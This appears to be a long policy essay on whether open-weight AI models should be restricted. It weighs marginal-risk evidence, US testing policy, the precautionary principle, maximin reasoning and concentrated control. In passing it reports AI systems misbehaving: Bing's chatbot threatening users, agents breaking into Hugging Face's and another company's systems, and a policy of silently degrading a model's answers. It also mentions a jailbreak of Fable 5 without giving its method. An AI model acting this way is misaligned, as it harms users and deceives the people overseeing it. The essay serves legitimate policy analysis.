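| Existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools | People have long made such images with Photoshop and face-swapping software |
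| Existing defences | Organisations layer their defences and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the tools are everywhere |
| Evidence that open models add risk | No known case of successful malicious use | People have made vast numbers of images, and non-experts can use models tuned to depict a particular person |
| Ease of defending against the added risk | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
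| Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released, even if future ones are safer |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. The test can therefore go against open models, and it did so in the case where there were already real victims.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. A study of biological weapons had reported that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet, so this did not establish that the models added anything. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed,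 but such a study cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk.

The same test is useful for newer claims. In 2026 Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. This is alarming, but it shows only that the model did not refuse. The marginal risk depends on whether the answer was correct and whether it gave a would-be attacker anything that a search engine or an older model would not.

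The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recorded a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness by its marginal risk.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that the test has limits. It does not weigh risks against benefits or account for the harm of keeping a model closed, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take control from people.

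They also found the evidence for benefits thin, and wrote that the size of the economic benefits of open models is largely undocumented. This is a problem for Brooks, who would weigh "proven risks against countervailing benefits". He asks for proof only of the risks, although he admits that the benefits are not guaranteed. Applying his standard of confidence to both would mean discounting many of the benefits too.

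### What has changed since 2024

Kapoor and colleagues were writing about the models of early 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open model. They knew of no malicious user who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #193* that the open model GLM 5.3 could compromise the Firefox browser. That report doesn't show that anyone has used the model to commit a crime, and Firefox's developers could use it to look for the same flaws. Even so, a 2024 finding of low marginal risk is no longer a good guide.

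Brooks also wrote in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Ten months later, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced bad actors. Mythos 5 is a closed model, so this does not refute what Brooks said about open models, but he can no longer rely on his claim about the best models.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS illustrate the evidence a developer can get before release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger GPT-OSS model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Two open models already available, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, did about as well. On this measure, the marginal risk of publishing GPT-OSS was small because people could already download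 something similar.

But the best models on the test, open and closed, also scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A release can add little risk because the existing risk is already high, and Kapoor and colleagues' comparison then gives a developer no reason to withhold the weights. The test also measured knowledge, and a lack of knowledge may not be what stops people from building weapons.

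Better studies of marginal risk have been slow to arrive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), citing Kapoor and colleagues, still says it is unclear how much more risk open models will pose than closed ones.

### The default in public policy

*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's July 2024 report, considers three approaches for the American government. The government could restrict the publication of weights, build the capacity to monitor models and respond to dangerous ones, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

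NTIA chose to leave developers free to publish weights while the government monitored the risks. It worried that restrictions would slow research on AI safety and drive talent and investment abroad, and that they would achieve little if other countries went on publishing. But it also saw a serious drawback in a hands-off approach, which would limit the government's ability to understand the risks as they developed. Monitoring would require test results, information about both open and closed models, and staff who could interpret them.

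The government has since given up some of that information. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that the Trump administration cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the federal government. A June 2026 executive order partly reversed this by setting up voluntary testing before release, and officials described the details to AI companies on 4 August. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that open models were exempt and that only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them for testing.

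Reports differ on whose open models are exempt. Ramkumar and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describe an exemption for models made by US companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, report that the policy does not apply to open models, without limiting this to US companies. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, who criticizes the exemption, takes it to cover Chinese models as well. The difference may not matter much in practice, because if only the makers of closed American models have to submit anything, a Chinese company with an open model has nothing to submit, even without a formal exemption.

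It is also unclear whether the exemption still stands, because the White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, says that open models exempt at first might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

American policy has continued to change since then. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September that includes audits and third-party evaluations. On 4 October the president announced a task force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report would be due in early February 2027. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*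 notes that the task force soon said developers must report security incidents. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to rewrite a frontier AI bill with stronger incident reporting. But the administration does not appear to have announced any change to the exemption by the start of December, so the exemption probably still stands.

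The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties, unless they are among the models it classes as posing systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. The reported American framework, by contrast, exempts open models at any level of ability. Brooks complains that open models have already crossed the European thresholds, and that their developers face standards and customs shaped mainly by closed models.

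### Replies to the demand for evidence

One reply to Brooks is that a policy of waiting for evidence may prevent that evidence from appearing. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the existing evidence is biased. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and most of AI's effects on society are hard to measure. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A record without disasters can also mislead, as nine successful launches did before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986.

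Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They notice the same tone in current debates about AI, and they criticise a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had company affiliations that the paper did not disclose.

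The history of tobacco, acid rain and climate change is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show whether open models are dangerous. The warnings were right in all three cases, and a fair comparison would include warnings that were wrong. Commercial bias can also lead companies to exaggerate a danger. Anthropic sells access to closed models and publishes much of the evidence about what attackers could do with strong models.

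Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about what to do next. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence at a fairly low cost. Their fifteen proposals include registering frontier models, reporting incidents and getting independent risk assessments. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent assessments.

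A ban on publishing weights would be a substantive rule, while requiring the evaluations and documented decisions that Brooks proposes would be a process rule. Casper and colleagues could therefore agree with Brooks on most of what a government should do now. Their real disagreement is with people who say the evidence is too weak to justify a restriction but oppose the tests that might improve it.

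The same objection applies to exempting open models from testing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exemption came partly from a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on open models. He agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says this does not justify exempting open models from requirements to reduce their risks. For instance, Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, whose closed predecessor got into an outside company's systems during a test. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the new version less rigorously because Meta plans to publish it.

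Ramkumar's account of the framework strengthens this argument. If the testing is only for models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, an open model that trails the frontier would not need it anyway. The exemption matters only for an open model that has caught up, and test results would be most valuable for such a model because nobody could withdraw it after release.

A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is true, but it only partly answers the objection, because an open model's safeguards are much easier to remove. A better reply is that evaluators can remove the safeguards before testing, as Seger and colleagues wanted, so that the results apply to the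 version attackers would use.

MacCarthy proposes banning models that fail, which is further than Brooks would like to go. He thinks the government could enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out computers. The need for substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune the largest open models, which Tse and colleagues point out, makes this more practical. But they also conclude that the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, and some of those will have their own computers or rent them abroad. MacCarthy accepts that enforcement would need international cooperation, particularly with China, but argues that the United States would have more leverage in negotiations if every model, open or closed, had to meet its safety rules before entering the American market.

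### What evidence would be enough

Brooks does not say how confident a government would need to be before restricting a model, so any account of what would satisfy him is partly a guess. Testers would probably have to compare people using the model without its safeguards with similar people using existing open models, and find a large difference. They would also have to show that suppliers, banks and software companies could not stop the extra attacks at a reasonable cost. Then someone would have to estimate what the public would lose without the model.

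For hacking, testers could gather much of this evidence before a catastrophe. They can give a model copies of real software on an isolated network and count the working attacks it finds that older models miss. These tests harm nobody, and the results are clear because each attack either works or fails. Testers would still be uncertain how quickly defenders could fix the flaws, but past experience with software updates would help them estimate that.

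The risk from biological weapons is much harder to study, because nobody can responsibly run the full experiment. Researchers have to use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and even those studies can take longer than the gap between model releases. They also need many participants. The novice trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and by a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take about three times as many people. If the comparison group had last year's open models instead of no AI, the difference between the groups would probably be smaller, and the trial would have to be larger still.

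Brooks's test is therefore unlikely to work in time unless he would accept results from substitute tasks. Part of his argument suggests he would not. He opposes restriction partly because the 2025 safety report found the "real-world impact" of AI on bad actors' ability to develop or use pandemic pathogens unclear. If only real-world impact counts, the evidence can hardly arrive before someone has tried to use a weapon, and the test would permit every release until then. If strong results on substitute tasks are enough, a government could act earlier, but it would have to decide how strong they must be. Supporters of release could answer much of the criticism by saying in advance which test results would persuade them to withhold a model.

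## Whether the precautionary principle also forbids restriction

Brooks argues that the danger of open weights is unproven. Some supporters of release accept that the danger is real but argue that withholding weights is dangerous too. Technology companies made this argument in their July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they add that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that concentrating advanced AI behind a small number of closed models "compounds that risk".

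The letter warns of three dangers in restriction. A few companies could end up controlling the most capable AI, defenders against cyberattacks could lack models as good as their attackers', and a closed laboratory could have a break-in or an accident that nobody outside it notices. How seriously to take each danger depends on the evidence for it. But if even one could be catastrophic, caution seems to count against withholding weights as well as releasing them, which is a problem for people who defend withholding as the cautious choice.

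Nvidia published the letter on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) pointed out that day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Axios reported that OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. A later copy from Microsoft lists about 270, including Amazon and SpaceX but still not Anthropic.

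Signing the letter is weak evidence of how dangerous a signatory thinks open models are. EleutherAI signed, although it had worked on keeping knowledge related to biological weapons out of such models. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, reports that OpenAI and Google, which both sell access to closed models, did not join the alliance that Nvidia formed three days later to share open security tools. Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*.

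The letter also has a double standard. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but much of their case against relying on closed models is about what could happen. They have some evidence, since an agent built on closed OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that month. But nobody has demonstrated that either closed or open models lead to a catastrophe. If possible harm counts against closed models, it also counts against open ones.

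### How precaution can forbid every option

The argument that precaution counts against both options is often called the symmetry objection in this debate, and critics of environmental regulation made it long before anyone applied it to AI. The best-known version comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) attacks the strong form of the principle, which shifts the burden of proof as the Wingspread text does. He argues that this form "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk and is therefore forbidden. In one of his examples, a country that bans nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal instead, and coal smoke also kills people.

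The same thing can happen with open weights. Suppose the rule is that nobody may do anything that might lead to a catastrophe until they have shown that it is safe. Moonshot cannot show that publishing its next model is safe, so the rule forbids publishing it. But the rule also forbids withholding it, because withholding might help a few companies gain lasting control over everyone else, and Moonshot cannot show that it won't. A government deciding whether to ban publication has the same problem, because it cannot prove that either choice is safe.

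Sunstein argues that the strong principle seems to many people to give guidance only because they look at some of the risks and ignore others. People dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, so deaths from a misused model may trouble them more than the lives that a cheap open model would have saved. They also worry most about dangers that come to mind easily, and they may ignore how unlikely an outcome is if it is frightening enough. When they concentrate on one problem, they tend to overlook the other effects of a rule that addresses it, a habit Sunstein calls "system neglect".

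These habits can distort anyone's judgment. Both a pandemic and a dictator with an army of drones are easy to picture. Someone who already runs a business on open models would see a ban as a loss.

Sunstein also mentions a belief that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. That belief explains less here, because a world in which a few companies rent out frontier AI is about as unfamiliar as one in which everyone can download it. An environmental regulator can often try to keep a river as it was, but neither side of this debate can claim that its default leaves things alone.

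John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, two American scholars of risk regulation, treat such cases as trade-offs between risks. A measure that reduces one risk may increase another, much as a medicine may have side effects, and a regulator has to compare the two. Sunstein quotes Graham as saying in 2002 that the American government supported precautionary approaches but thought a universal precautionary principle was mythical, "like a unicorn".

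Comparing the risks avoids the paralysis, because a regulator can choose the option with the smaller total risk even though no option is safe. But the regulator needs some idea of how large each risk is, and that is missing for open weights. Comparing the risks is therefore the right approach, but it doesn't make the decision much easier.

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains a related objection that the philosopher Neil Manson made in 2002. Manson considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution. This resembles Blaise Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics reply that there might instead be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes them for believing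 out of fear. If a mere possibility is enough, the possibility of such a god is an equally good reason not to believe out of fear. Manson thinks the catastrophe principle has the same problem, because any precaution might conceivably lead to a catastrophe.

It is easy to invent possibilities like this for AI. A published model might give a terrorist the idea for a new weapon. It might also give a student the idea for a drug that stops the next pandemic, in which case withholding the model would lead to millions of deaths. Or the drug might have a side effect that nobody discovers until half the world has taken it. Adding more possibilities like these doesn't bring anyone closer to a decision.

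### Which dangers are credible enough

The usual answer to Manson is that a danger requires precautions only if there is some evidence for it, which excludes catastrophes that someone has merely imagined. The philosopher Hopster collects several versions of this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Stephen Gardiner's restriction to "realistic outcomes".

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests checking whether an opposite effect is equally plausible. The terrorist's lucky idea and the student's lucky idea roughly cancel out, because there is no more reason to expect one than the other. Anthropic's warning that Mythos 5 could help well-funded groups is different because it is based on tests. Publishing the weights might also help defenders stop such groups. But Amodei, in his post for Anthropic, worries that biology favours attackers. He thinks a capable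 enough model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to put in place even in the best case.

Hansson's check also applies to the dangers of restriction. Withholding weights might help a few companies or a government gain lasting control, but publishing them might help an authoritarian government watch and repress its people with a model it could not have built itself. If the two effects were equally plausible, the fear of entrenched control would not favour either option. They may well not be, but anyone who cites this fear to argue for release has to explain why withholding makes such control more likely overall.

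Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that requiring evidence does not fully answer the symmetry objection. If the harms of a precaution also meet the evidence standard, the principle again recommends both for and against it. The requirement therefore rules out the lucky student example, but a credible danger from concentrated control would still count against restriction.

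A regulator could raise the standard until only one of the two dangers meets it. But Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard is too high, the principle no longer covers the cases it was meant for, where the evidence is thin. It would also be suspicious if a regulator chose the standard after seeing which danger would meet it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more direct reply, that Sunstein attacks a principle hardly anyone holds. He assumes that any risk triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. But most versions apply only to severe dangers, and history suggests that the two risks are usually unequal.

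The first half of this reply is good. In a shorter version of his argument for the Cato Institute, Sunstein himself notes that the strong principle is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. A principle with that limit would exclude many of the drawbacks of restricting open weights, such as higher prices for start-ups. Sunstein later defended his own narrower principle, which applies only to catastrophes. But that limit does not settle the dispute over open weights, because people who fear concentrated control think it could be a catastrophe.

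The history is less helpful because the usual examples, such as asbestos, come from a collection of cases in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers. That selection makes waiting look worse than acting. The possible harms of acting were also different in kind, since an early asbestos ban would have cost money and perhaps weakened fire protection, but nobody thought it might lead to tyranny.

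### Steel's test for a precaution

Steel's own answer is that a precaution has to be proportionate, and he gives this a more exact meaning than usual. A proportionate precaution passes two tests:

- **Consistency.** The version of the principle that recommends the precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass the first test, a less costly one is better.

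In Steel's sense, a version of the precautionary principle specifies a harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. Suppose a version sets the standard of evidence so low that people must avoid any action that might contribute to a catastrophe. This version cannot consistently recommend a ban on open frontier models, because the ban might also contribute to a catastrophe.

A supporter of the ban could move to a higher standard, under which people must avoid an action if there is scientific evidence of a specific way it could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's tests may be enough to count against publishing a model like Mythos 5. If there is equally good evidence that the ban would lead to a catastrophe, the standard forbids the ban too, and the symmetry objection still applies. If not, the ban is consistent with the standard, and the objection fails against this version of the principle.

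Changing the remedy can also make a precaution consistent. A permanent ban might concentrate AI enough to count as a serious danger under the same rule. A three-month audit before release probably would not, because it would only briefly extend the lead that closed laboratories already have. If the rule allows both, the less burdensome one is better, which will usually be the audit. An audit may not always give enough protection, but anyone who wants the ban has to explain why an audit would be insufficient.

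Steel illustrates the consistency test with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. A government can describe a pre-emptive war as a precaution, but the war is itself very dangerous. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend the war, the principle cannot justify it, however frightening the threat. The same test should be applied to drastic restrictions on AI.

Steel rejects two easier replies to the objection that restriction carries catastrophic risks too. The first is that a precaution is always against a particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is guarding against infection, and whether they will help to breed resistant bacteria is a separate matter. A biosecurity agency might similarly say that its job is to prevent pandemics and that the concentration of AI is someone else's job. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore plausible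 and significant harms that a decision would cause. Even if an agency's job is narrow, somebody in the government still has to consider all the decision's effects.

The other response relies on the common belief that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A developer that publishes a dangerous model acts, while one that withholds the weights only refrains from acting, so perhaps the harms of publishing should count for more. Steel replies that a government also acts when it enacts a regulation, and is responsible for the harm that results. This argument may therefore support a company's choice to withhold its own weights, but it gives much less support to a law that makes other companies withhold theirs.

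One company keeping one model private hardly changes who controls AI, but the effect may be large if every company does the same. Hansson warns about cases like this, where each decision is cautious by itself but the decisions together are not. Small increases in the risk of misuse add up in the same way.

### When to choose the least bad worst case

Some philosophers interpret the precautionary principle as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when the evidence is poor, but it can be far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5, which is a silly choice if things will go badly only 1% of the time.

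Gardiner therefore restricted the rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), using ideas from the political philosopher John Rawls. According to the encyclopedia, he would apply maximin only if four conditions hold:

1. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.
2. Nobody can estimate their probabilities reliably.
3. The people deciding care little about any gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
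4. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst outcomes.

Buying insurance is one of his everyday examples. Most people would rather pay a small premium than risk losing their house, even if they have no idea how likely a fire is.

If a model is strong enough, releasing its weights probably meets the condition that the outcomes be realistic. Anthropic's warning makes a biological catastrophe credible for a model like Mythos 5, but such a catastrophe is much less realistic for a small model that mostly looks up facts.

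Probability estimates are unreliable for biological weapons, since even the randomised trial of novices could not establish whether AI helped or hindered them. They are more reliable for hacking, which is easier to test, although testers still cannot say how likely criminals are to use a model's attacks to cause a disaster.

One condition for using maximin is that the possible gains matter little, which is doubtful for open models. Researchers, small companies and poorer countries can benefit a lot from open models, and it would be strange to tell them that these gains hardly matter. The economist Jonathan Aldred more plausibly interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to make up for them. Someone could think this about a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity. The case for maximin is also stronger if people can get most of the benefits another way,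 such as through structured access, because they then lose less when weights are withheld.

Maximin is reassuring only if the option it selects has an acceptable worst outcome. Otherwise, it replaces one intolerable danger with another. Steel's summary of Gardiner makes this condition explicit by requiring the precaution to ensure that people avoid the catastrophe. So even if mass death is obviously an unacceptable outcome of release, as an advocate of withholding will say, the worst outcome of withholding must still be acceptable.

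Climate change illustrates the last condition. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares the worst result of taking precautions, which is wasted money ("Unnecessary Expenditure"), with the worst result of not taking them, which is a barely habitable planet ("Methane Nightmare"). The first is bad, but it is much better than the second.

According to the symmetry objection, withholding weights does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, because it could lead to permanent domination by whoever controls the best AI. If so, Gardiner's last condition fails and his rule does not apply. This does not make release the cautious choice, but the case for withholding can no longer rely on his rule.

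Advocates of withholding could defend the rule by arguing that concentrated control is unrealistic, or that people could recover from it. Both replies might be correct, but they depend on evidence about how such control would arise and how long it would last. Advocates also have to show that withholding would prevent the misuse catastrophe, which it may not do if another developer publishes a similar model.

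Gardiner's critics doubt that his rule would be much use anyway. Steel says that its conditions describe an easy decision, on which many different rules would lead to the same choice. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, the choice is obvious without the rule. The rule gives little help in harder cases, where a precaution requires a large sacrifice or may fail.

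In *There is no core to precaution*, Thalos (2009) supports the title's claim with the example of systems of navigation, where people combine precautionary practices that nobody could rank from weak to strong. Precautions with open weights may be similar. Filtering the training data and releasing a model in stages protect people in different ways, so it is misleading to think of them as weaker versions of a ban.

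### An invented example with two catastrophes

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the comparison between the two dangers. A developer can release a model or withhold it. Release brings a sure benefit of 2 but might lead to a misuse catastrophe with a harm of 1,000. Withholding brings no benefit and might lead to entrenched control by a few companies, with a harm of 800. We first assume that only release can lead to the misuse catastrophe and only withholding can lead to entrenched control.

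| | Release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Sure benefit | 2 | 0 |
| Possible catastrophe | Misuse, which costs 1,000 | Entrenched control, which costs 800 |
| Worst outcome | −998 | −800 |

Maximin favours withholding because the worst outcome of withholding (−800) is better than the worst outcome of release (−998). It would favour withholding even if entrenched control were almost certain after withholding and misuse were extremely unlikely after release.

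Now suppose that withholding cuts the chance of misuse from 0.5% to zero and raises the chance of entrenched control from zero to 0.2%. On average, withholding prevents a loss of 5 (0.005 × 1,000). It also adds a loss of 1.6 from the risk of entrenched control (0.002 × 800) and gives up the benefit of 2, for a total loss of 3.6. Withholding is therefore better by 1.4 on average.

If withholding instead raises the chance of entrenched control to 0.5%, the expected loss from the added risk is 4 (0.005 × 800). Adding the lost benefit brings the total to 6, so release is better by 1. The two options break even when withholding raises the chance of entrenched control by 0.375 percentage points.

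Maximin is just as fragile as a decision that depends on a fraction of a percentage point in the chance of lasting domination. Nobody can measure that chance so precisely, so a sensible person may distrust such a decision and find maximin tempting. But suppose the developer withholds the weights and a tiny chance of the misuse catastrophe remains, because a thief might copy them or someone else might publish a similar model. The worst outcome of withholding is then a loss of at least 1,000, compared with 998 for release. Maximin now favours release, and would do so even if withholding made misuse a thousand times less likely.

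The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Hansson with the same feature. A lake seems to be dying, and people can add a chemical that might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the chemical will work, others that the lake will recover without it, and others that the lake will die either way. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin recommends doing nothing.

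A different rule, minimax regret, compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the best one available. Adding the chemical needlessly would be 5 worse than leaving it out, while leaving it out when it would have worked would be 7 worse than adding it, so this rule favors adding it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution is about avoiding the worst case. But many people would consider treating the lake the cautious choice, so "be cautious" is not a precise enough instruction even when everyone agrees on the numbers.

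Some decision rules fall between maximin and a plain average. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, shows how someone can give worst cases more weight without ignoring everything else. As a crude illustration, we can return to the case in which withholding raises the chance of entrenched control by 0.5 points, and count misuse one and a half times because it is the worse catastrophe. Withholding then prevents a weighted loss of 7.5 and causes a loss of 6, so it is better by 1.5. Two people could agree on every probability and loss in the example and still choose differently because one is more averse to the worst outcome. If they disagreed about which catastrophe was worse, the extra weight could just as easily favour release.

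Both options in the example are also extreme. Suppose an audit followed by a staged release would cut the chance of misuse by 0.3 points, raise the chance of entrenched control by 0.05 points and give up 0.5 of the benefit. It would prevent a loss of 3 and cause a loss of 0.9, for a net gain of 2.1 over immediate release, compared with 1.4 for full withholding. Real measures may not work this well, but a government that considers only a ban and immediate release could miss one that does.

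### Why the dangers need not balance

The two dangers in the symmetry objection cancel out only if their chances are roughly equal. In the example, withholding removes a 0.5% chance of one catastrophe and adds a 0.5% chance of the other, so the ordinary benefits of open models decide the matter and developers should publish. But those equal chances are only an assumption of the example. If one of them were 0.2%, the dangers would no longer cancel out.

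Some decision theorists recommend treating outcomes as equally probable when nothing is known about them. Critics reply that this creates an illusion of control. Hansson calls the underlying mistake the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats an uncertain world as if it were a casino, where the odds are known. Not knowing which of two dangers is more likely is different from knowing that they are equally likely. There is usually some information, even if it is not good enough for a precise estimate.

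The symmetry objection proves that "better safe than sorry" is not a complete argument for withholding weights. Withholding them has dangers too, and anyone who counts possible catastrophes from release has to count possible catastrophes from restriction by the same standard.

The objection does not show that the dangers are equal, so it cannot make release the default. Withholding a very dangerous model could still be the cautious choice if restriction would do little to concentrate control of AI, or if people could easily undo the concentration later. It could be reckless if restriction would probably give lasting control to a few companies or governments. The answer may also depend on the restriction, since a permanent ban on open frontier models could entrench that control far more than delaying one model by a few months.

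## Concentrated control of AI as a rival catastrophe

Capability concentration means that only a few firms or governments control the most capable AI. People who warn about it may mean either of two things, only one of which is a catastrophe.

Concentrated control of AI could lead to dependence or, worse, domination. If only a few companies offer the best models, everyone else has to accept their prices, terms and refusals, and may lose access overnight. This dependence can be expensive and humiliating, but people can recover from it. Under domination, whoever holds the best AI uses it to take political power and keeps it, perhaps permanently. That might be as bad as a pandemic caused by a misused model, so the symmetry objection rests on the risk of domination. There is already plenty of evidence of dependence, which is easy to mistake for evidence of domination.

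### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of dependence comes from June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US Commerce Department put both models under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order.

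The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) also notes, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

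The flaw was a jailbreak. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. This is Anthropic's account of its own tests, and outsiders have little to compare it with because the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

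The department restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. By then Anthropic had added a filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

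A business that had built its product on downloaded weights would have been unaffected on 12 June. That is a real advantage of open models, and it matters most to foreigners, whom the order targeted. But the harm was limited, because customers could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's, and most regained access to Fable 5 within three weeks.

People who want to withhold weights can also cite the episode. If the jailbreak had been as serious as the government feared, somebody would have needed to switch the model off quickly, which is impossible once weights are published. The off switch may therefore be worth having, but it is harder to defend letting one department use it without giving detailed reasons. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI, which limited the initial release of GPT-5.6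 that month at the government's request, warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

Companies can also use their control without being ordered to. In a July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski criticizes the company for thinking the decision was its to make. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons and that most leaders of frontier laboratories are thoughtful, but he does not think good intentions can replace accountability.

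### From safety rules to domination

None of this amounts to domination, but the programmer and teacher Jeremy Howard made the best-known argument that safety rules could lead to it. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of frontier models.

Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen: nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a restricted service. The people inside the company keep the full version, which is much more powerful. They can use it to build the next model faster, so their lead grows. If enough information passes through their service, they can also shape what everyone else reads and believes. This power attracts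 ambitious people, who try to take over the organisations that have the weights or to steal copies. Howard thinks the groups that end up with the technology "could become more powerful than any state", and that their power might be impossible to undo.

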